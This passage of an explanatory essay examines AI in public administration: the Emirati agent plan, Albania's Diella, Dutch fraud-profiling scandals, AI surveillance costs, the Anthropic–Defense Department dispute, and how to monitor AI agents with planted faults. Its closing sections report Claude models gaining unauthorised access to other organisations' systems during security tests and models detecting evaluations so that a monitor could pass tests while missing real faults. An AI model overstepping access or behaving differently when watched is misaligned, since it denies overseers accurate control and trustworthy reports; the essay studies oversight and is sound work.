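The procurement and tax agents raise the same question in a milder form, since their decisions can also affect the livelihoods of suppliers and shopkeepers. Al Olama described a government policy, but a worker could rely on it in a dispute only if it appeared in a law or published regulation that defined what counts as affecting a livelihood.

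### The control tower and who could use its records

Every agent in the federal government will have to connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower. It logs each action an agent takes and "every specific thought", by which he presumably means the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. AI systems and people continuously audit the logs to make sure that no agent exceeds its permissions. Al Olama compared those permissions to the "maker and checker" rule in banks, where one employee enters a payment and another has to approve it. He spoke of the tower as something that already exists, but so few agents have been launched that it cannot have monitored much.

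Even if AI can reliably audit AI, the tower is a means of control, and the government that deploys the agents also keeps the records of what they did. A complete log would have saved Asimov's canal engineer only if someone outside the system could have read it.

Al Olama was clear that if something harms a citizen, the institution that deployed the agent is responsible, so it cannot excuse itself by blaming the computer. This matches the distinction between the three parts of delegation, because the task moves to the agent while the duty to answer for it stays with the ministry. But he did not name a forum that could make the institution answer. It is also an open question whether blaming an institution is enough when no individual was at fault.

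Several bodies could act as a check. The Cabinet can mark a minister down or remove him, but it also set the deadline he was hurrying to meet. The tower's auditors may be able to stop an agent, though they work for the government. The Federal National Council, the country's advisory assembly, can question ministers but cannot dismiss them. A court would be the most useful to an individual. To win there, a worker would need to see the log of his own case, and the judge would need a rule about when an agent's mistake counts as the ministry's fault. The government evidently thinks such rules need writing down for health care, at least. In May the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in that field, which will include provisions on legal liability and patients' rights.

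### Arguments over the Emirati plan

Supporters mainly cite speed and capacity. At the May retreat, Al Olama warned that governments slow to adopt agentic AI would fall further behind in capability, and Luukas Ilves, co-founder of an initiative called The Agentic State, described the Emirates as a government that drives change. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that the computing infrastructure was largely in place and that redesigning policies and procedures would be harder. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, and satisfaction with priority services was 92%. These figures make it plausible that the agents will work well for most people, but they show little about what happens to a person whom a system wrongly refuses, because the satisfaction rate would group that person with everyone else in the other 8%.

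Within weeks of the plan's announcement, two former officials called it reckless in a commentary for Project Syndicate and described speed of adoption as "a vendor's metric". Ramos had worked on AI ethics at UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh on digital policy in the Slovenian government. They argued that an agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, and that nobody may be able to trace the cause afterwards because each step of the agent's work builds on the last. They also objected that citizens end up having to prove their innocence when the state ought to justify its action. They based this on welfare systems in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States that wrongly took money or care away from people.

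They were writing before Al Olama described the limit on livelihoods or the control tower, and both measures partly address their concerns. The systems in their examples cut people's incomes or care, which the limit should rule out. A full log would also help an investigator trace a chain of decisions. But neither measure deals with the burden of proof. In one of their imagined cases, a migrant worker loses his residency because an agent cannot read his employer's filings. The control tower's records might show nothing wrong, since the agent had permission to read the filings and to reject those it found incomplete. The worker would still have to find out what had gone wrong and persuade someone to look at it.

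### Diella's title and powers

Albania did nearly the reverse. It gave the title of an office to a piece of software and moved very little work to it.

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to official figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month Edi Rama, the prime minister, presented it as a member of his new cabinet. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reported his promise that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". This would have been an unusually bold delegation of public power, because much of Albania's corruption takes place in procurement.

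Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella, saying in a statement quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* that the government was not delegating final decisions to it and only wanted it to process data quickly. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* cited the head of AI at the agency that built Diella as saying that procurement would not be left to the software alone. A month after the appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot". The government had not published Diella's training data, code or arrangements for human supervision.

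The legal documents describe Diella more cautiously than the speeches do. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama on 12 September 2025 with a decree whose second article made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that this is why Diella is not on the list of ministers Begaj decreed three days later. The Albanian Government's page on the new cabinet lists Diella under the prime minister, as one of his responsibilities. English versions of the decree differ on whether Diella is a virtual minister or a virtual ministry.

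So the decree settled in advance who answers for Diella, which few governments have done for any AI system. It is less clear what Rama answers for, because setting up and running a tool is different from awarding a contract with its help. If a roads authority rejected a bid because Diella had found a document missing, the authority's officials would hold the legal power and have to defend the rejection. Rama would answer for the quality of the tool, so he and the officials could each plausibly blame the other.

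On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. Screens showed an avatar in traditional costume, which told members that it was constitutional even if it was not human. Opposition members walked out. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an AI minister had no basis in the constitution, because a minister is a physical person who is accountable to citizens.

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes a better case for handing procurement to software in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*. He thinks greater reliance on algorithms may be defensible in Albania, since corruption is a recognised problem there and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical job. But he worries about losing officials who argue with their superiors or delay carrying out orders they think are wrong. Their resistance slows a government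 down but also restrains it, and a ruling coalition that fixed the criteria in software would no longer face it. Livermore accepted Rama's announcement of Diella as accurate, so his argument applies less to the system that actually exists.

### The agency that built it

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs much of the state's digital infrastructure. It reports directly to the prime minister, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. On 18 December 2025 a special court placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest, as NOA's *Përfundon procesi për masat e AKSHI-t* (2025) reported. Prosecutors accuse both women of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders and of belonging to a structured criminal group. In November 2026 prosecutors were still investigating the agency's tenders,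 and Karçanaj, by then no longer director, had to report to them regularly.

The accusations concern the agency's own purchasing, not anything Diella did, but they bear on the promise of incorruptible tenders. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* describes two methods that prosecutors allege. In the first, officials unlawfully set criteria that favoured certain companies. Software that checks bids against the published criteria would apply rigged criteria as written, and the winner's record would look clean. In the second, two businessmen allegedly pressured and intimidated rival bidders into dropping their appeals. Better automated scoring would not protect a company that is too frightened to appeal.

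Rama defended the agency by saying that it had saved Albanians over 600 million euros and more than 7,000 years of queueing. That may be true, but it does not answer an accusation about tenders. The prosecutors are an example of an effective forum. They can demand documents, question people and seize property. Because there were people to investigate, they have been able to use these powers against officials whom the prime minister was defending.

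### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the two decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister responsibilities not found in the constitution or in law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November.

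The judges agreed with much of the critics' argument about accountability. They held that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace them. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the court's conditions for any use of AI in exercising public power: a clear and foreseeable legal framework, human and institutional supervision, protection against bias, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. A government may delegate a task to a machine, but the body or official to whom the law gave the power always keeps the authority and the responsibility, and cannot use the technology as an excuse to avoid answering for the result.

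The challenge failed because the court could find no procedure that fitted it. The judges considered three:

1. The court can review acts that lay down general rules. These provisions concerned one man, the newly appointed prime minister, and did not by themselves create any new power or structure.
2. It can settle disputes between institutions over their powers. A fifth of the members of parliament may start such a case only if someone has infringed a power of their own, and these members had not identified one.
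3. It can examine whether an office-holder was eligible for the post. Diella holds no office, so there was nobody to examine.

On the third point, the opposition argued that Diella could not be a minister because it was not a person. The court agreed that Diella was not a person, calling it a program without legal capacity, and concluded that it was neither a minister nor a ministry. Oddly, this meant there was no appointment to annul. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* rightly stresses that the court did not declare the appointment constitutional. It declined to rule on that question, and the decrees remain in force.

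Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the court should have decided the substance of the case. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a choice of image because it conflicted with the laws on how the state is organised. The government's website gave them some support, since as late as May 2026 it still described Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the first ground was enough. He objected that the majority had also decided points nobody had raised, which might make it harder for others to bring those points to court later.

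The disagreement is about whether a title that carries no power can do any harm. Under the majority's answer, the decrees create no powers, so nobody can cite them as the legal basis for a decision by Diella. That is a practical advantage, though the opposition may not have wanted it. The court also said that AI in public administration needs a clear legal framework, and Hazizaj had told DW that Albanian law touched only on side issues. Neither this ruling nor any other has settled whether Rama may run such a system without that framework.

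A company that lost a tender could be the first to test this. It would have suffered harm itself and would have a specific decision to challenge. It could cite the Constitutional Court to argue that a contract Diella had in effect awarded was not awarded by anyone with the legal authority to do so. But it would first have to find out that Diella was involved.

Another case is already under way. In February 2026, Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reported that Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, had asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend Diella as a minister. Bisha says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania. The government calls the lawsuit meaningless. Unlike the 39 members of parliament, Bisha has a personal stake, but her complaint is about her image, so a ruling on it would not settle who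 decides a tender.

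## Machines that monitor citizens

Software can change a person's life without the authority to decide her case if officials use it to choose whom to investigate, as tax, welfare and border agencies in many countries do. The Emirati "red line" around livelihoods would not obviously rule this out, because the software only produces a list and an official makes every decision about the people on it.

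### From records to a flag

Automated monitoring usually takes four steps. For a housing benefit, they might look like this:

1. The agency joins records. It matches each claim with tax returns, rent records and the address register, usually through an identity number. One mistyped digit can attach a stranger's income to a claim.
2. Software computes a score for each claimant. People may have written the scoring rules, or a model may have learned them from past cases.
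3. Managers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets a flag. They may pick a fixed score or simply take as many of the highest scores as their staff can handle.
4. An action follows, such as a request for receipts, a home visit or a stopped payment.

A weakness of the second step is that the past cases include only people someone chose to investigate. United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* warns that a fraud system may concentrate on certain communities because inspectors looked at them more often in the past. Suppose 1% of claimants cheat in each of two districts, and inspectors have checked 1,000 people in the north and 100 in the south. They will have caught about ten cheats in the north and one in the south. A model that learns only from the list of proven cheats will treat a northern address as a sign of fraud, and the next inspections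 will go mostly to the north again. The agency can reduce the problem by also recording the honest people its inspectors checked, and by checking some claimants at random.

### The arithmetic of rare offences

If 1% of a million claimants commit fraud, 10,000 are guilty and 990,000 are honest. A system that catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags only 5% of the honest would flag 9,000 guilty people and 49,500 honest ones. Only about 15% of its 58,500 flags would be correct.

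The system produces many false flags even when it works as designed, because honest claimants outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them affects many people. The company that sold the system could truthfully say that it classifies 95% of claimants correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of them.

A flagged claimant is 15 times as likely to be cheating as one picked at random, so an agency that can check only some files has good reason to start with the flagged ones. But a flag is a poor reason to stop anyone's payments, since more than five in six flagged claimants are honest.

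Managers can move the threshold. The middle row of the table repeats the figures above, and the other two rows use invented rates to show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Guilty people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right | Guilty people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% | 4,000 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Low | 9,800 | 198,000 | 5% | 200 |

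Lowering the threshold from high to medium flags about 15 more honest people for each extra fraudster caught, and lowering it from medium to low flags about 186. The right threshold depends on how much a missed fraud costs and what the agency does to the people it flags. If the agency only asks them for a receipt, the low threshold may be tolerable, but if it stops paying their rent, even the high threshold leaves almost 5,000 honest households short of money. Choosing the threshold is a political decision, although in the software it may be a single number that a technician can change.

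The rarity of the offence matters as much. If only 0.1% of claimants cheated, the medium threshold would flag 900 guilty people and 49,950 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. Checking 58,500 flags at two hours a file would also keep about 70 officials busy for a year, and an agency without that many to spare may be tempted to stop payments before checking.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

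The best-known case of what can happen after a machine flags a citizen comes from the Netherlands. The official findings put more of the blame on officials and how they enforced the law than on the algorithm, which press accounts often treat as the cause.

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays it before it can check the claim and later takes back any money the family was not entitled to. This was a political choice, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), and it made the system vulnerable to abuse. From 2011 the office focused more on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected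 benefits in their names.

In 2013 the office started using a "risk classification model" trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. The office also said that in principle they checked everything above 0.8. The official who received a file could not see which indicators had raised its score. During the check the payment could be late, and the parent would usually get a request for documents.

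One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The head of the office said not being Dutch raised the risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The data protection authority found documents showing that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. The office dropped the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors.

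The model did not use dual nationality and treated someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport as Dutch. Press accounts differ from the findings on this point. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), for example, reported that the tax authority used dual nationality as a criterion for extra fraud checks. The office did hold such data unlawfully, and officials looked it up when they investigated suspected organised fraud. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the office still had the nationality details of 1.4 million Dutch citizens four years after it should have deleted them.

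Officials did some of the crudest profiling themselves, without the model. In January 2014 they received a tip about 120 to 150 tax returns with false deductions, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They then retrieved the records of every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and the tax authority later called the search disproportionate. A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, officials retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. They classed 246 as risky and decided to write to them.

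According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds of being selected by the risk model in 2014 were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else. The odds of being selected by CAF, a team of officials that pursued suspected organised fraud, were 16.10 times as high. CAF sometimes looked up the model's scores, but the tax authority said CAF did not use them to choose its cases. The figures do not show how much of the gap nationality itself caused, since people of foreign descent may also have differed in income or in the childcare they used. They suggest, however, that removing the model would have left a great deal of unequal treatment in place.

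The penalties also predated the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) traces them to the 1980s and 1990s, when Dutch politicians toughened sanctions for social security fraud. The tax authority applied that approach to childcare benefits, which began in 2005, eight years before the model. It sometimes made parents it had wrongly treated as fraudsters repay thousands of euros. In 2017 the national ombudsman found the authority's approach disproportionately harsh, and an official advisory committee later concluded that it had deliberately taken enforcement to its limits and beyond. A more accurate model would have referred fewer honest parents to officials, but any it did refer would have faced the same treatment.

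The data protection authority found that the office had broken the law by keeping the dual nationalities of Dutch applicants, by using nationality in the risk model and by using it to look for organised fraud. It also found the last two practices discriminatory. It held the minister of finance responsible and fined him 2.75 million euros in his official capacity (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The authority imposed a separate fine of 3.7 million euros for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered more than childcare benefits (DutchNews, 2022). A parliamentary report criticised institutional bias and found that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and Mark Rutte's government resigned.

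This took years, partly because the tax authority gave wrong answers. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority that it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The head of the benefits office did not correct either statement until April 2019. One employee had also deleted his searches of applicants by nationality, citing data protection rules, so investigators could not tell how often he had run them.

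### SyRI and later profiling

In the childcare case the office broke existing law, but another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), failed because the law that authorised it was itself unlawful. SyRI applied risk models to personal data from many public databases and flagged possible benefit and tax fraud. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

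On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A state may interfere with that right only as far as is necessary in a democratic society, for aims such as preventing crime. The court found that the legislation did not meet this requirement and declared it non-binding (Dommering, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*, 2020). The judgment does not rule out using software to look for fraud. Because the court reviewed the legislation itself, its ruling did not depend on whether SyRI had been wrong about any particular person.

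Dutch agencies were still using data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement in May 2026, when the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended a temporary halt until safeguards exist. The government had set up the commission partly because of the childcare scandal. NL Times reported that the commission saw "explosive growth" in the government datasets that agencies link to assess people's risk.

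US immigration enforcement works in a similar way. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, cites a November 2025 Associated Press investigation which found that the Border Patrol was monitoring US drivers and detaining people whose travel patterns looked suspicious. Smuggling is also a rare offence, so although a quick trip to a border town and back may be typical of smugglers, far more of the people who make one are visiting their parents.

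### What monitoring gains and costs

The case for monitoring starts with public money lost to fraud. The group behind the Bulgarian fraud was able to take large sums because the office paid before it checked. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, argues in the university's article that AI makes checking cheaper, faster and more continuous, so that an agency no longer has to wait for an annual audit. Earlier checks can also help honest people. The Dutch office said its model was meant to catch mistakes while families were still receiving advances, so that they would not face a large bill at the end of the year.

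The evidence on safety is thinner. The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* notes that the Chinese government credits facial recognition in public places with reducing crime, but that government runs the system and has an obvious interest in saying it works.

The Dutch record gives some support to another argument for such software, that it treats people more equally than officials do because it applies the same rules to every file. The model's odds ratio was about half that of the CAF team. Investigators could also establish from its scorecards which indicators it had used and until when, while the record of the official's searches was gone. But the model's ratio of 8.39 was still far from equal treatment, and a model that consistently applies a discriminatory rule discriminates in every file.

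Ramos and Stojmenova Duh objected that the Emirati plan reverses the burden of proof, and the same objection applies to flags. A Dutch parent with a high score had to send documents while her payment was on hold. The official who asked for them did not know what had raised suspicion, so the parent could not know what she needed to prove. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out incorrect debt notices for years before legal challenges exposed the problem. The size of this burden depends on what action follows a flag and how easily people can appeal.

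Agencies also reuse data for purposes that people did not expect when they gave it. The Dutch benefits office had a proper reason to know whether an applicant was a foreign national, because a foreigner's right to benefits depends on lawful residence. It then used this information to score risk and search for fraud. The tax blacklist included people on unproven suspicion, and according to the press report in the AI Incident Database, being on it raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefits.

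Self-censorship is harder to demonstrate because people leave no record of what they decided not to write. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI surveillance can chill speech, and they cite a March 2025 report that the State Department planned to use AI to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas". A student who doesn't know which posts the software would flag has good reason to avoid the whole subject, which makes the effect plausible but does not measure it.

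### How many people a state can watch

Until recently, the cost of staff protected most people from close surveillance. A police force could collect far more video and phone records than its officers could review. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, argues that manpower was the real limit on surveillance and that AI removes that limit.

Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, estimated that having AI watch all of America's roughly 100 million security cameras would cost roughly 30 billion dollars a year. He assumed that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million frames per camera a year. Each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell processing, at a price of 10 cents per million tokens, so each camera costs about 315 dollars a year. If human guards did the work instead, each watching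 20 screens, with five guards sharing each post around the clock, the country would need 25 million of them.

Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI to keep falling tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to 300 million dollars within two years. His estimate leaves out the cost of getting the footage from the cameras' many owners, storing it and sending someone when the software finds something. The estimate of 30 billion dollars comes to about 90 dollars per resident, less than the 140 dollars a year that Bostrom allowed for his imaginary "freedom tags".

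Flags do not become more reliable when analysis costs less. Suppose a government screened all 340 million people in the United States for an offence that one person in 100,000 commits, with the same error rates as in the benefit example. The screening would flag 3,060 of the 3,400 offenders and about 17 million innocent people. No police force could follow up so many flags, so the government would have to raise the threshold, ignore most of the flags or automate the follow-up as well.

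Besides using cameras, American agencies buy sensitive data about Americans from commercial brokers. The ACLU and CDT argue that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a person's phone location history, so Patel is too sweeping when he says that the Constitution does not protect records held by third parties such as banks and phone companies. Staff at leading AI companies, quoted in the essay *I want the deal that the US government got*, say that such data is still scattered and takes a lot of human work to connect. They expect that AI could connect it for hundreds of millions of people at once.

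### Anthropic and the Defense Department

This possibility was central to a dispute between Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had used a version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

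Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, he argued, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". According to Fox News, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal".

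The two sides seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If mass surveillance is always illegal, a contract for all lawful uses already excludes it, and the department would have given up nothing by accepting Anthropic's clause. But Amodei was worried about analysis of purchased data, much of which is probably legal and would therefore be allowed under such a contract.

The department also objected to Anthropic setting the limit. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may refuse the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a vital product. This argument has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the clause gave the company less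 control than the word "veto" implies. The limit was purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though it said the department was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's power to exclude Anthropic under a different statute. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*,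 the majority attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term, not to the company's public advocacy. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier. They do not settle whether it may use AI to analyse purchased data about millions of Americans, and the people in that data are not parties to either case. Those people could not have relied on Anthropic's clause, because the department could avoid it by buying a model from another company. An act of Congress could bind the department whichever model it used.

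## Machines that monitor other machines

Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used Claude, so even a clause the department had accepted would have depended on the department's honesty. A government has a similar problem with the AI agents it runs. It can forbid them to stop a payment without evidence, but somebody has to check that they obey, and they produce far more records than officials can read.

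Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which are written records of what a model did. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and the company wanted to know whether it had overlooked further cases. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,700 working years to read them all. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, though it was the same kind of system as the ones under review. Anthropic hardly had an alternative to machine review, and a government that gives much of its work to AI agents will be in the same position.

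### The regress of guardians

The argument that such arrangements can never be enough has three premises:

1. An agent that can do serious harm needs a monitor.
2. A monitor can do serious harm itself, by letting a fault through or by blocking something it should have allowed.
3. A monitor is an agent.

If every monitor needs its own monitor, the chain must either end with one that nobody watches or loop back on itself, because no government has an endless supply of monitors. In *AI auditing AI*, an opinion piece about AI in government, Shark raises this problem and answers that humans must stay involved at some point. The chain would then end with a person, who would still need a way to tell whether the last machine had done its job.

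*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel lecture in economics, is about a problem much older than computers. He began with the Roman satirist Juvenal, who joked that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because he cannot trust the guards. Plato had been more hopeful, and a character in the *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz disagreed with both, because he thought that guardians plainly need oversight and that it often works even though "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

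Hurwicz's solution starts from the idea that enforcement succeeds when people in an institution find illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. A guardian who already does better by doing his job does not need another guardian above him. Hurwicz described several ways to achieve this, some of which suit software much better than others.

Some rules can be enforced without a guardian. Hurwicz mentioned car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The benefits agency could do something similar by building its payment system so that no payment stops without a code from an official. The assessor could not then cut off the tenant's rent, whatever its assessment of her, and would need much less monitoring. This makes the first premise irrelevant, but the agency loses some of the speed it bought the agents for.

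Hurwicz also believed in "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. Some judges are like this. A monitoring model might be too, but monitoring is supposed to establish, among other things, whether a particular model can be relied on in that way.

Where there are no intervenors, voters can be the final monitors in the chain. If inspectors are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a reason to control the inspectors. Self-interest can also lead officials to act against corruption without an election. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers. Both solutions depend on somebody finding out about the wrongdoing. Unlike a bribe, a fault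 that a machine auditor has missed may have no witnesses.

Finally, the guards can form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz said this works if watching produces truthful behaviour. Three copies of one model could easily form such a circle without meeting his condition.

### Paying a monitor to find planted faults

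The sting shows that somebody can catch a bad guardian, but not how to make an ordinary guardian do tedious work that nobody else can check. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) works out a contract for this.

Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her if it does not match the bills. She has no time to check his count. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him a bonus for finding none, he will report none without counting. With a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his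 wage.

The full example has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday effort worth 1 dollar, and monitoring costs Robinson the same. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked. If he rests, he learns nothing. The owner cannot see what either of them does, but each day he privately tells Friday to work or, occasionally, to shirk. Suppose he tells Friday to work on 90% of days. On a day when he asks Robinson to monitor, he then pays Robinson as follows:

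| Secret instruction to Friday | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Work (90% of days) | $1.11 | nothing |
| Shirk (10% of days) | nothing | $10 |

If μ is the probability that the owner tells Friday to work, Robinson is paid 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting "worked" and 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting "shirked". If he monitors, he always gives the right answer and earns 2 dollars on average, or 1 after subtracting 1 for his effort. If μ is 0.9 and he rests instead, always reporting "worked" earns him 1.11 dollars on 90% of days, and always reporting "shirked" earns him 10 dollars on 10% of days. Both average 1 dollar, so guessing leaves him no better off than monitoring. If the owner raises both payments by a tenth, monitoring leaves him with 1.20 dollars and guessing with only 1.10.

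The owner pays Friday only when he has told Friday to work, has asked Robinson to monitor, and Robinson reports that Friday worked. If the owner asks for monitoring one day in five, he must pay Friday 5 dollars on those days to make up for the other four. The owner can save effort by ordering fewer checks and fewer days of shirking, but he needs some of both. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "worked" every day without looking, and Friday would soon notice. The payments also grow as the tests become rarer. If the owner tells Friday to shirk one day in a hundred, Robinson's reward for spotting it is 100 dollars.

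Rahman extends this to any finite group of people with a finite number of choices. He proves that, whatever the members want, an owner can get as close as he likes to a chosen pattern of behaviour if and only if every way of disobeying it would show up in the reports under some conduct that he can occasionally arrange. The regress ends because a planted fault will expose any shortcut that changes what a monitor reports. A shortcut that never changes his reports, whatever anyone else does, doesn't matter, because he still catches the workers just as well as he would by monitoring properly.

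The proof depends on assumptions that a government may not meet. Rahman points out that Friday could tell Robinson what his instructions were, letting both of them rest, and that the payments may become larger than anyone can afford. The scheme also needs an owner who wants the truth. Rahman sketches a version with a second worker in which the payments add up to zero, so the owner gains no money by misstating the reports. But a minister whose career depends on fast adoption of AI still has other reasons to prefer an auditor that finds little.

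### When the monitor earns nothing

American airport security already tests its baggage inspectors with planted faults, by superimposing pictures of bombs on their X-ray screens. Unlike an inspector, a software monitor earns nothing, so wages cannot motivate it.

Training can preserve part of the incentive. Developers reinforce behaviour that scores well, so they can plant faults in the training material and give correct reports a high score. This shapes the monitor before the agency starts using it but provides no reward afterwards. The company that supplies the monitor does respond to money, so the agency could keep planting faults while the contract runs and pay the company according to how many the monitor finds. This would apply Rahman's idea to people again.

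Planted faults can also measure how many faults a monitor catches, even if the monitor has no goals. The benefits agency could mix 200 invented claims, each wrongly refused, with the real ones, and no tenant would lose money. If the machine auditor flagged 180 of the invented claims, the agency would know that the auditor catches about 90% of faults of that kind, but not how well it catches kinds that no one thought to plant.

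The measurement is also worthless if the monitor can tell planted claims from real ones. Suppose it catches 95% of the planted faults but only 60% of the real ones. The agency's records would show 95%, and the missing tenants would not appear anywhere. Rahman's contract requires that Robinson not learn Friday's instructions, and a monitor that recognises a test has in effect learned them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated than the previous model did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later models always to detect evaluations unless OpenAI changes its approach. OpenAI's finding concerns models under test in general, but a monitor built on such a model could well have the same ability.

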